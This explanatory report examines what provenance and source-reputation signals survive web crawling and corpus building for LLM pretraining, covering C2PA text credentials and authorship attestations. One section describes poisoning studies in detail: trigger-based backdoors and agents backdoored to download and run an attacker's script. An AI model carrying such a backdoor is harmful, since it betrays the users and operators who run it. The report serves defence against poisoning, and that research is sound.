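# Provenance and source-reputation signals for crawled web text

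## What a crawl records about a web page, and what it leaves out

Provenance is the record of who made a text, when they made it, and who has handled it since. That record is thin for most of the text that large language models learn from. Developers first train a model on a pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). They take most of it from the open web, where anyone can publish and few pages carry a signature that a machine could check. Most open corpora begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of crawled web pages. Its October 2026 archive alone holds 2.16 billion pages.

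Anyone who can publish on the web can plant a poisoned document, which is text placed to make a model trained on it behave as an attacker wishes. Several proposed defences rely on source reputation, a score or rating that a site or author earns from past behaviour, links or human judgement, and that applies to everything they publish. A developer could give pages from trusted sources more weight in training and pages from unknown sources less. Whether this would keep out pages that an attacker can easily write or place depends first on what the developer can find out about a page's source, which is limited by the crawl and the processing that follows it.

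### From the web server to the archive

A crawler requests a page by its URL, or web address. The server returns response headers, which describe the reply, followed by the page's HTML. The crawler saves both in a WARC archive file. *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (ISO, 2017) requires four fields in each record: an identifier, a length, a date and a record type. Other fields can hold the URL, the server's IP address, and digests, which are short fingerprints of the stored bytes. The format has no field for the page's author or publication date.

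Common Crawl publishes a sample record of a hospital's page about its emergency services. The record contains the URL, a fetch time of 15:30:35 UTC on 4 December 2013, a digest, and 5,765 bytes of text. From these details, a reader can conclude only that a server answering to the name in the URL returned a page with that text at that time. Anyone can also check the text's integrity, meaning that it has not changed since some reference moment, by recomputing the digest later and comparing it with the recorded one. The record does not show what happened to the text before the fetch.

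The response headers add a little information, such as a Last-Modified date for the page, but the site's operator controls that date and can easily falsify it. Common Crawl releases each crawl in three forms: WARC files with the raw responses, WAT files with parsed headers, links and other metadata, and WET files with plain text. For the June 2026 crawl, Common Crawl lists 82.68 tebibytes of compressed WARC files and 5.69 of WET files. A developer who starts from the WET files therefore gets about 7% of the compressed volume, without the response headers or HTML. A separate index has one row for each page, and *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* lists its contents as host, language, file type, fetch status and a pointer to the stored bytes.

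### From the archive to the corpus

The builders of the large open corpora usually start from the WARC files, so they have the headers and the HTML, but they discard most of this. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), documents the whole process for 104 Common Crawl snapshots. The counts below come from that report, and the right-hand column follows from what each step does.

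| Step | Documents left | What disappears about origin |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | Response headers, metadata in the page's head, the markup that separated an article from the comments under it |
| URL blocklist, rule-based filters, English filter | 38.8 billion | Nothing from the pages that remain |
| Removal of exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | Addresses and fetch dates of the other copies |
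| Removal of near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | Every near-copy except the one fetched last |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | Long site notices and other text that recurs across pages |

Text extraction loses the most provenance information. The software looks for the main text and discards menus, footers and code, so a byline inside the article survives as ordinary text, but an author's name in the page's metadata is lost. The Olmo team used the extraction tool Resiliparse, which, according to *CORTEX* (2026), does not reliably recover structured metadata such as the publication date. The *CORTEX* team ran a second tool, Trafilatura, to recover this metadata. The other pipelines in the *CORTEX* comparison do not extract metadata.

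Extraction often keeps comments too, but removes the markup that set them apart. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, point out that the later filters evaluate whole documents and do not distinguish a site's own text from what visitors submit. They estimate that a comment aimed at a random crawled page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching a finished corpus.

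The URL blocklist, which removes spam and adult sites, is the only Olmo filter that directly uses a page's source. A similar list in *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl, cut 41.4 billion unique documents to 39.1 billion, a loss of about 5.5%. The other Olmo filters use the page's text. *FineWeb2* (2025) reports that about 40% of all documents pass as English at the threshold that Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, chose for its FineWeb corpus. Ai2 trained its quality classifier to distinguish chat transcripts, instruction data and plain-language explanations from a sample of general web text, so a fluent, helpful-sounding page can score well whoever wrote it. The folders in Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool*, the collection from which the Olmo team drew its training data, group web pages by topic and quality tier, not by site.

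Deduplication can also leave a text with the wrong address. The Olmo team kept only the most recently crawled document from each cluster of near-copies, discarding the earliest copy, which is often the best evidence of where a text first appeared. If a junk site copies a newspaper article and the crawler reaches the junk site last, the article stays in the corpus under the junk site's address. A trust weight, a number that raises or lowers a document's influence in training according to its source, would then be based on the junk site instead of the newspaper.

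Nor does deduplication do much against an attacker who varies the wording. The *FineWeb Datasheet* gives the arithmetic for a common near-duplicate test, MinHash. The software breaks each document into overlapping five-word sequences, computes 112 hash values from them, and sorts these into 14 groups of 8. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 values agree in at least one group. For documents with similarity *s*, measured on those sequences, the probability of a match is

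1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

MinHash deduplication with 14 bands of 8 hashes has a 56% chance of matching two pages with a similarity of 0.7, and a 92% chance at 0.8. At 0.3 the chance is below 0.1%, so a set of pages that share one planted phrase and little else would pass the deduplication step.

The datasheet also prints a complete FineWeb record, for a recipe on allrecipes.co.uk. The record contains the text, an identifier, the name of the crawl, the URL, the crawl date, the path of the WARC file, the language, a language score and a token count. Ordinary training uses only the text, which credits an idea to Tony, a chef, but doesn't name the writer. A privacy step replaces email addresses throughout the corpus, which removes another clue to authorship. A researcher can use the identifier and file path to find the original response and recover the lost clues, as long as the archive keeps the file.

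Some corpus builders keep more metadata than usual. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reduces 786 million documents extracted from German academic websites to 111 million unique texts. For each text, it keeps summaries of the URLs, timestamps and capture counts, with links to different versions served from the same URL. *open-html* has 24 columns of metadata per page, including the Last-Modified header and the title and description from the page's head. The usual record is therefore thin partly because builders choose to keep less. But many of the extra columns hold what a site states about itself, and an attacker can fill those in as easily as anyone else.

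### Who wrote it, and when

*Ultra FineWeb L1*, a corpus of crawled web pages, includes an article from a local newspaper, the *Atmore Advance*, about a production of *The Sound of Music*. The text contains the line "Published 7:24 am Sunday, August 13, 2000" and a byline for Robert Blankenship, the managing editor. The metadata holds the URL and a fetch time of 19 July 2025, almost 25 years later. The page could be given several dates and attributed to several people or organizations, and the crawler observed few of these.

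| | What a crawl observes | What the page can claim |
|---|---|---|
| **Who:** registrant, who holds the domain name | The name only; registrars keep the holder's details elsewhere and often hide them | Usually nothing |
| **Who:** site operator, who runs the site | A server answering to that name, sometimes with its IP address | A masthead or an "about" page |
| **Who:** account holder, who posted the text | Nothing | A user name |
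| **Who:** actual author | Nothing | A byline |
| **When:** written | Nothing | A date in the text |
| **When:** published | Only that it happened before the fetch | A printed date, a date in the URL, a Last-Modified header |
| **When:** first archived | Available from a search of older crawls | Not a matter for the page |
| **When:** fetched | The time, to the second | Not a matter for the page |

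In the Atmore case, the URL also contains the date 2000/08/13, which matches the printed line. The newspaper's publishing software probably generated both, so the match adds little evidence. The byline reads "By By ROBERT BLANKENSHIP", apparently because a template added "By" to text that already had it. If so, someone or something other than the author may have loaded the article into the present site. These details are no reason to doubt the article, but a page with an invented editor and an invented date from 2000 would leave the same kinds of fields in the corpus.

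The date a page was first archived is more reliable than a date supplied by the site, because the archive records it. But a page can be online for years before a crawler finds it, so the first capture may be much later than publication. The June 2026 crawl included 479 million URLs, nearly a quarter of its pages, that no earlier Common Crawl archive contained. An operator can also replace the text at an old URL, so an early capture is evidence only for the text captured then.

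### Provenance, integrity, reputation and truth

Suppose a stranger posts a comment under an article in a respected newspaper, falsely reporting that a local bank has failed. A crawler stores the page, and a year later the digest still matches, which shows that the stored copy has not changed since the fetch. The page also has a good reputation, because the newspaper's reputation is applied to everything on its site. The comment's provenance is missing, since the record does not show who wrote it. None of these three properties, integrity, reputation or provenance, would reveal that the comment is false. Better provenance, such as the signed statements of origin in content credentials, could identify the person or organisation behind a text, but it would not make the text true.

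### How few documents an attacker needs

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether poisoning requires a fixed share of the corpus. If it did, thin provenance would matter less as corpora grew, because an attacker would have to supply more text. For example, 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens. The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla-optimal ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions and used three random seeds per configuration, for a total of 72 models.

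The team implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and write normally otherwise. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the team compared the perplexity of the models' output, roughly how improbable its tokens are, with and without the trigger. A rise of 50 was enough to indicate visibly degraded text.

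The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the Chinchilla-optimal corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% of the corpus for the largest. Training on more than twenty times as much clean text did not protect the largest model. In a second experiment, the team resumed training Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, to add a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. The number of poisoned documents again predicted success across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, though further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

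Souly and colleagues put the documents straight into the training data, so the study did not test whether a crawler, extractor or filter would have dropped them. They also did not take the pretrained models through realistic post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The attack produced gibberish on demand, a simple behaviour, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters, small by current standards. The models were also trained on modest amounts of clean text for their size. By comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model has a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens, some 40 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting controlled text into a corpus at all, not the number of documents, because an attacker with one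 guaranteed page could make it longer.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, studied post-training and more harmful behaviour together. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb with poisoned documents mixed in, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's script. When poison made up 0.1% of the corpus and the trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was a rare string, it did so on 10.5% of prompts.

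The team also tried the rare string with only 2,500 documents. In a single training run, the agent still issued the command on 1.4% of prompts, and never without the trigger. Those documents contain about 500,000 tokens, close to the volume that reliably produced gibberish in the earlier study, so the figure of 250 documents does not apply to every behaviour. The team did not test the much stronger file-path trigger with so few documents, so the figure may be close for some behaviours.

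Even 2,500 documents are a very small part of a web-scale corpus, and 250 documents in Ai2's web pool of 9.7 billion would be one in 39 million. If a source filter stopped 99% of an attacker's pages, the attacker would have to place 25,000 pages to get 250 through. That is a serious obstacle for someone who writes each page by hand, but a much smaller one for someone who uses software to post automatically.

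## Content Credentials for text and what survives a crawl

A developer who wants to favour trusted sources needs a way to check that a text comes from the source it names. One proposal is Content Credentials, which are signed statements about an item's origin that travel with the item. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, published the first version of the standard in December 2021. Early versions dealt mostly with images, audio, video and PDF files. C2PA (2026) added plain text in version 2.3, dated 5 January 2026, and methods for web pages and source code in version 2.4 that April.

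### From assertions to a timestamp

Suppose a newspaper's publishing software signs an article. The software first creates assertions, which are separate statements about the article. One might name the program that created the file, and another might list later edits. A third holds the hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the article, which works like the digest in a crawl record.

The software then writes a claim that lists every assertion by its address and hash, in a layout that C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* also describes. This list lets one signature protect all the assertions. If someone alters an assertion, its hash no longer matches the entry in the claim.

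Next, the software signs the claim with a private key. Only the holder of the private key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it with the matching public key. The assertions, the claim and the signature together make up a manifest. A program that edits the article later can add its own manifest. A validator, the software that checks manifests, compares the newest manifest with the content.

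The public key comes in a certificate, the same kind websites use for encrypted connections, in which an issuer vouches for the key's holder. A validator trusts the certificate if it leads back to an issuer on a trust list. C2PA maintains such a list and, since version 2.0 (January 2024), has intended it for certificates that identify hardware and software. *Identity Assertion* (2024) explains that the signature comes from the vendor of the tool that made the manifest. A signature on a photograph therefore identifies a camera or an editing program, and naming the photographer requires a separate identity assertion.

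The hard binding cannot cover the manifest that contains it, so it lists an exclusion range of bytes to leave out of the hash. In one of C2PA's examples, the hash skips 4,213 bytes starting at byte 9,960. A validator skips the same bytes, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one.

Finally, the software can send the signature to a timestamp authority, an independent service that signs it together with the current time. C2PA describes a timestamp as "proof of existence" at that moment. Because certificates expire, the timestamp also lets a validator establish years later that the certificate was valid when the software used it.

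C2PA calls a manifest valid if its signature and hashes check out, and trusted if the certificate also leads to an issuer on the validator's trust list. Neither status means that the article is true. C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether a set of provenance data is good or bad.

### Three ways to attach a manifest to text

Encypher, a company that helped write C2PA's rules for text, maintains a code library for all three methods in version 2.4.

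| Method | Where the manifest goes | What the hash covers |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | A script element in the page's head, which holds the manifest, or a link element, which points to it | The whole HTML file, apart from any script element that holds the manifest |
| Comment block | A marked block in a comment or in front matter, the settings at the top of some text files | The raw bytes of the file, apart from the block |
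| Invisible characters | The end of the text | The text in a standard Unicode form, without the invisible characters |

For HTML, Encypher recommends the link, which keeps the page small. The comment block can also hold either the manifest or its web address. An example in writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text* puts the block in a comment on the first line of a Python program, with the manifest's address between a BEGIN marker and an END marker.

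Invisible characters are for text that has no head or comments, such as a chat message or a passage copied from an article. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a software library from WritersLogic, the specification reserves this method for cases where no other is feasible. It is also the only method that puts the manifest into the running text, the part of a web page that corpus builders keep.

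### Turning a manifest into invisible characters

The method uses variation selectors. These are Unicode characters that normally follow another character and request a particular form of it, such as the coloured version of an emoji. They have no shape of their own, so most software displays nothing for them. Unicode numbers them in two blocks, with 16 starting at U+FE00 and another 240 starting at U+E0100. That makes 256, which is also the number of values a byte can have, so every byte can have its own selector. For a byte with value *b*, the rule is:

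- if *b* is less than 16, use the character U+FE00 + *b*;
- otherwise, use the character U+E0100 + (*b* − 16).

The invisible part of every signed text starts with the same eight bytes, the characters C2PATXT followed by a zero byte. The letter C has the byte value 67. Subtracting 16 gives 51, or 33 in the hexadecimal notation that Unicode uses, so C becomes U+E0133. The other six characters follow the same rule.

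| Byte | Value | Selector | Size in UTF-8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 67 | U+E0133 | 4 bytes |
| 2 | 50 | U+E0122 | 4 bytes |
| P | 80 | U+E0140 | 4 bytes |
| A | 65 | U+E0131 | 4 bytes |
| T | 84 | U+E0144 | 4 bytes |
| X | 88 | U+E0148 | 4 bytes |
| T | 84 | U+E0144 | 4 bytes |
| zero | 0 | U+FE00 | 3 bytes |

The eight bytes take up 31 bytes in UTF-8, the usual encoding for web text. A version number, a length and the manifest come next. A manifest of 4,213 bytes would take between 12,600 and 16,900 bytes in this form. A 500-word news story is about 3,000 bytes, so the invisible part could be four to six times the size of the visible text.

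Before hashing, the software converts the text to NFC, a standard Unicode form, because some characters have more than one encoding. The é in "Café", for instance, can be a single two-byte character or an e followed by a combining accent, which together take three bytes. The two versions look the same but would produce different hashes without this conversion.

To sign the word "Café", the software converts it to NFC, which gives five bytes, and hashes them. It records in the manifest that the invisible part begins at byte 5, counting from zero, and then appends the selectors. A validator finds the selectors, checks their position, removes them, converts the remaining text to NFC and compares hashes.

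Conversion to NFC helps only when the rewritten text has the same length in bytes as the original. Suppose a program along the way rewrites é as two characters. The word now takes six bytes instead of five, so the selectors begin at byte 6. Converting the word back to NFC restores the original five bytes, but the position in the manifest is now wrong. In Duale AI's *c2patxt*, a separate implementation of the method, a text in NFC validates and the same text in decomposed form fails, although nobody has edited either.

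### The objection from Unicode specialists

On 13 January 2026, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) brought the scheme to the attention of the Unicode Technical Committee, which maintains the Unicode Standard. Constable and Hadley accept that the characters are valid but argue that C2PA's use of them does not conform to the standard. The standard defines the sequences in which selectors may appear, and a long run of selectors that encodes binary data breaks those rules. They add that the relevant section does not explicitly mention conformance.

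The committee had already considered a related proposal for two invisible control characters that would declare the use of AI. It generally agreed with its reviewers that such information belongs in higher-level markup and that invisible control characters may break search and the shaping of text on screen. Constable and Hadley concede that this argument would probably not have persuaded C2PA, whose design is unlikely to harm search or shaping. They make no formal proposal, but ask whether Unicode should clarify its rules, publish better guidance or set up a formal relationship with C2PA.

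C2PA kept the method in version 2.4 three months later, though Duale AI notes that the specification still lists it as under review. The dispute matters to corpus builders because a text-cleaning program that deletes selectors outside the permitted sequences would be consistent with Unicode's rules but would also delete every manifest of this kind.

### Why C2PA covers text at all

Constable and Hadley suggest that the European Union's AI Act created the urgency. Article 50 requires providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it as artificial, and it covers text as well as images, audio and video. Specialists might take "text" to mean structured formats such as HTML and PDF, but Constable and Hadley warn that regulators might expect a mark even in a plain text file. They report that Microsoft planned to argue for excluding plain text.

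The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before that date. The amendment includes a transitional period for labelling synthetic content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Duale AI says this period covered systems already on the market and ended on 2 December 2026. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

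The EU's 2026 code and guidelines on AI-generated content don't oblige anyone to use C2PA. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code in June. According to Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*, the code covers marking text, with machine-readable methods where technically feasible. Duale AI reports that the code names no technical standard. In its July 2026 guidelines, the Commission tells providers to rely on publicly available standards for detection, but allows them to use their own method where no such standard exists.

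Magnus (2026), in *Where an AI Watermark Can Hide in Plain Text*, reports that Anthropic announced in August that it would attach C2PA manifests to images and other files from its Claude models. For plain text, the company chose an imperceptible watermark instead and did not explain how it works.

Article 50 also has a different aim from a source filter. It requires AI providers to mark machine-generated text, but does not require newspapers to sign what their reporters write. The marks could help a developer find and remove synthetic text, but they would not stop an attacker, who could delete them or use a downloadable model that adds none.

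### A signed article on its way into a corpus

Suppose the newspaper signs its article by each method in turn and Common Crawl fetches the page. The page then goes through steps like those used for Olmo 3. Training software also splits long documents into pieces that fit the model's input.

| Stage | HTML head | Comment block | Invisible characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw WARC file | A manifest inside the page survives; a linked one needs a separate fetch | The block survives, but may only point to the manifest | The manifest survives |
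| Text extraction | The manifest disappears with the head | The block disappears from an HTML page but can survive in a raw code or Markdown file | The manifest survives if the extractor keeps the characters |
| Hash check on the extracted text | Impossible, because the publisher hashed the HTML | Fails after any change to the file's bytes | Fails after almost any change to wording, spacing or position |
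| Unicode normalisation | No manifest left to check | Fails if the bytes change | Passes only if the length in bytes stays the same |
| Splitting | No manifest left to check | The block normally stays with the first piece, which no longer matches the hash | The manifest stays with the last piece, which no longer matches the hash |
| Deduplication | A signed and an unsigned copy look identical | A surviving block adds a few words to one copy | The copies differ only at the end |

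These outcomes follow from each method's rules, and much less has been measured directly. Duale AI has tested Unicode normalisation, as described above, and has run a set of text alterations on 300 documents. It reports separately whether the invisible characters survive and whether the hash still matches, because an alteration can leave every invisible character in place and still change the words that the hash covers. Encypher states that the characters survive copying and pasting. Duale AI agrees only for applications that preserve variation selectors, and it has not tested Slack, Notion, Discord or Google Docs. None of these tests involves a web crawl or a text extractor.

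A manifest stored in invisible characters will probably fail its check after extraction. An extractor sets the paragraph breaks, keeps or drops captions, and may put the headline first. The hash would match only if the newspaper's software had produced the same text, down to the last space. Even adding a headline above an otherwise perfect copy moves the manifest and makes the check fail. The developer could not then tell from the check whether someone had tampered with the article.

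In the HTML method, the hash covers everything in the page that the server sends, including menus, advertisements and any reader comments in the HTML. A site whose pages vary by visitor would have to sign each response separately. If a newspaper signs pages as it delivers them, it also signs the readers' comments, so the false report of a bank failure from the earlier example would carry the newspaper's valid signature. If the newspaper signs the page before the comments arrive, the hash will no longer match once its server adds the first comment to the HTML.

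A visitor could also spoil the check on an article by pasting a signed passage into a comment below it, if the site leaves the invisible characters in and the extractor joins the two texts. The combined text would then contain more than one manifest. Encypher's library reports an error in that case. Duale AI's software can sometimes identify which manifest belongs to the text, but gives no usable manifest when it cannot.

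Deduplication can discard the signed copy. A 600-word article might exist in two versions, a signed one with invisible characters at the end and an unsigned one without them. An exact comparison treats them as different texts. MinHash compares five-word sequences, and each version has 596 of them. If the software treats the invisible characters as part of the last word, only the final sequence differs, so the similarity is about 99.7% and a match is practically certain. Olmo 3 keeps the copy that the crawler fetched last, which could easily be an unsigned copy on another site.

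An attacker might exploit the same rule against a developer who removes text marked as AI-generated. The attacker could copy a genuine article and attach a manifest that declares it synthetic. If the crawler fetched the copy last and the developer removed duplicates before filtering, only the copy would remain, and the filter would delete it.

A developer can avoid many of these failures by checking manifests in the WARC files before extraction and storing the result next to the URL. The plain-text WET files don't work for the HTML method. Someone also has to fetch each linked manifest before the publisher moves or deletes it.

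C2PA also allows a publisher to keep manifests in an online repository and find them through a soft binding, which is a fingerprint of the content or a watermark inside it. A fingerprint can match near-copies, so a developer could in principle use one to look up an article after extraction. But a fingerprint that still matches after extraction may also match after an attacker adds a sentence. The hard binding would detect the added sentence, but it would also reject an extract that nobody had tampered with.

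### Weaknesses in the signatures themselves

The problems so far arise even if C2PA's cryptography works as intended. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examines whether it does, and concludes that C2PA does not meet its own security goals. The researchers, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and the company Hacker Factor, studied version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and C2PA's programme for certifying products. They also analysed the core protocols with formal methods, which model mathematically what an attacker can do.

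Their examples are images, but most of the findings should also apply to text because text manifests rely on the same claims, certificates and timestamps.

The first weakness is that timestamps can be replaced. The signature protects the content, and the timestamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp. Anyone can therefore remove it and attach another, as Golaszewski and colleagues did with a test image. Validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original. An honest timestamp authority always uses the current time, so this substitution should make an item look newer than it is, not older. That could still mislead a developer who uses signing dates to decide which of two copies came first, because an attacker could give the original a later date and present a copy as the earlier version.

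The second weakness is in how C2PA handles stolen or misused keys. The issuer can revoke the certificate for such a key, but C2PA makes it optional for validators to check for this, because a live check can reveal to the issuer which items someone is examining. C2PA also forbids downloadable lists of revoked certificates, although Golaszewski and colleagues consider these lists better for privacy than live checks.

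The photographer Adam Horshack showed that a Nikon Z6 III could be made to sign an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid, but neither tool mentioned the revocation.

The two products disagree even though both conform to C2PA's rules, so developers who ran different validators over the same crawl could end up with different sets of signed pages. Golaszewski and colleagues blame missing information in manifests, permissive rules and a certification programme that relies largely on what companies report about their own products and does not examine source code.

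Anyone can also change the bytes in an exclusion range without breaking the signature. Google's Pixel 10 Pro excluded the location data in its photographs, so researchers could insert a false location that a validator then displayed. In a text, an exclusion range that covered more than the manifest would let someone add words, so a validator for training data would need to reject such a range.

Certificate expiry matters more for a corpus than for a news photograph. An image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State validated in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file had not changed. According to C2PA, a signature with a trusted timestamp can be checked indefinitely, but not every implementation supports this. Duale AI's software does not check timestamps, so its result changes from valid to invalid once the certificate expires. Many of the crawls behind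 Olmo 3 were years old by the time Ai2 used them. A developer who validated such an archive only when building the corpus could find that the certificates behind many genuine signatures had already expired.

C2PA has fixed some of these problems. Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro incorporate some of their suggestions, but that version 2.4 addresses none of their remaining concerns. Version 2.3 lets software record which version of the specification it followed, which should reduce disagreements between validators, but the field is optional. C2PA does not seem to have published a detailed reply. Golaszewski and colleagues call the system a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

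### What a signature tells a corpus builder

If everything works, a valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed the text. Duale AI, whose software produces such signatures, states that they do not show whether the text is accurate. They identify the signer only if the person checking already has reason to trust the certificate's issuer.

An attacker can get a valid signature for free. The introductory example in Duale AI's documentation creates a key, makes a self-signed certificate, and signs a text in a few dozen lines of Python. The resulting signature counts as valid but untrusted. An attacker could sign 250 poisoned documents in one run of the program.

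Requiring trusted signatures would make poisoning harder, but perhaps not by much. C2PA's trust list covers tools, and a certified writing program would sign poisoned and legitimate documents alike. The Nikon case shows that even a camera maker's key can sign content that the camera never photographed.

A missing signature is weak evidence too. C2PA does not prevent someone from removing a manifest completely, so a copy without one may still be genuine. Epstein's *C2PA and media authentication* adds that adoption across software and platforms remains limited and that AI image generators and similar tools are the most common users. There seems to be no published count of newspapers or other text publishers that sign their articles. The software is also at an early stage. The writerslogic library for comment blocks is at version 0.1.1 and Duale AI's is at 0.2.0, and Duale AI still plans to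 raise four ambiguities in the rules for invisible characters with C2PA. Ai2 published Olmo 3 in 2025, before any of the three methods was part of the standard, so a rule that excluded unsigned pages would have removed essentially all of the model's web documents.

Signatures would be more useful to a developer who kept a separate list of known publishers' keys. An outsider could not easily imitate a newspaper on that list, and a signed article could still be traced to the newspaper after another site copied it. The signature would only confirm which publisher signed the article, so the protection would depend on the developer's judgement of each publisher. It would also depend on revocation checks, which many validators do not make, and on publishers signing their own articles but not the comments underneath.

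## Attesting who wrote a text

An attestation is a signed statement by an identified party about a text, and there are several kinds. A C2PA signature identifies only a tool, so C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* refers developers who want to name people or publishers to a separate body, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which has its own attestation method. News organisations share a list of verified publishers, and authors' societies license a mark for books written by people. Researchers have designed personhood credentials, which show that the holder is one real person without naming them.

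### Identity assertions

CAWG's identity assertion is a signed statement inside a manifest. The named person or organisation, or a service acting for them, signs a list of hashes that must include the hard binding, so the signature covers the article itself. One manifest can hold several of these statements. A reporter might sign one, an editor another, and the newspaper a third that endorses both. A signature generally means, according to *Identity Assertion*, that the named party authorised the item or took part in producing it, so it does not prove who wrote the sentences.

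An organisation can sign with its own certificate. An individual without one can use an identity claims aggregator, a service that collects evidence of who someone is and signs for them. Suppose a freelance writer registers with an aggregator by sharing a credential from a digital wallet. When the writer finishes an article, the publishing software sends the aggregator the list of hashes and a token for the writer's account. The aggregator returns a credential that ties the stored identity to those hashes, and the software adds it to the manifest.

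The strength of the evidence depends on what the provider checked. It may have inspected a government document or confirmed that the writer belongs to an organisation. Or it may have confirmed only that the writer controls a social media account or a cryptocurrency wallet, either of which an attacker can create for almost nothing. The credential records the type and date of the check, so a crawler that has the manifest and the original bytes could accept only credentials based on document checks.

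The crawler's operator must also decide which aggregators to trust. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Using the CAWG identity assertion*, the manual for an open-source library, warns that anyone can create one type of identifier and sign credentials with it. The library therefore trusts no aggregator until the user adds it to an allow-list. However, an untrusted aggregator does not affect the library's overall verdict on a manifest. The library can report a manifest from a certified writing program as trusted even if it contains an unverified claim that a famous journalist wrote the article. A developer who stored only the overall verdict would have no record that the claim was unverified.

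### Lists of verified news publishers

The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) maintains a public list of news publishers' signing certificates. Participants include the BBC, CBC/Radio-Canada, Agence France-Presse, Deutsche Welle and a few other European organisations. The IPTC verifies each applicant's identity, and a certificate authority confirms that the organisation is registered and that the person requesting the certificate acts for it.

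The IPTC policy, last updated in November 2026, excludes from its list any certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several organisations, because listing it would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers. Expired certificates stay on the list so that software can still check older items, which would help developers who work with old crawls.

The publisher list is the easiest of these schemes for a crawler to use. The crawler can download the list and look for the certificate that signed an article. But the article has to be signed, and the IPTC's own validation demo works on images. The IPTC also states in *Media Provenance* that it makes no claims about the truth of what publishers produce.

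### Certificates of human authorship

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors put a "Human Authored" mark on books that contain no more than a trivial amount of AI-generated text. According to Literary Hub, more than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by the time the Guild opened the scheme to non-members. The Society of Authors launched a British version in March 2026. Dillon (2026) reports in *Human Authored* that it covered more than 1,400 authors and 2,000 books after almost six months. The Writers' Union of Canada followed in late November.

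The author signs a licence agreement promising that a person wrote the book. The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* says that the Guild checks the author's identity but not the text, because it knows of no truly reliable test. Critics call this an honour system. The Guild replies that publishers rely on similar promises in every book contract, and that an author who lies can face claims for breach of contract, trademark infringement and possibly fraud. *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), a newsletter by a writer who worked on the Canadian scheme, accepts that the declaration is a promise and does not prove that a person wrote the book.

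Digi.no's *Lanserer merkeordning for KI-fri litteratur* reports that Books by People, a British certifier, interviews publishers and then examines each book's manuscript history and rights agreements.

A crawler could verify very little of this. Anyone can search the Authors Guild's database by title, author or registration number, but one registration covers every edition with substantially the same text, so a matching title would not confirm the words on a particular page. The Guild also certifies only books so far, though it plans to add articles. More fundamentally, the mark would not protect against poisoned documents that an attacker writes by hand, and 250 of them at 1,000 characters each would be about as long as a short novel.

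### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) sets two requirements for these credentials. An issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder uses a different pseudonym at each service, so that neither the services nor the issuer can link the pseudonyms. Before signing a credential, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one. This check might rely on a tax number, a passport or a biometric scan. A forum could use the credentials to allow one verified account per person without learning anyone's name.

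World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises to verify that they are human. By its own count, it has verified about 18 million people, roughly 0.2% of the world's population. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that Zoom and several financial companies are adopting its badges to keep out malicious bots.

A user would normally present such a credential when opening an account. The user's crawled posts would contain no record of it unless the site added one, so the developer would have to trust the site.

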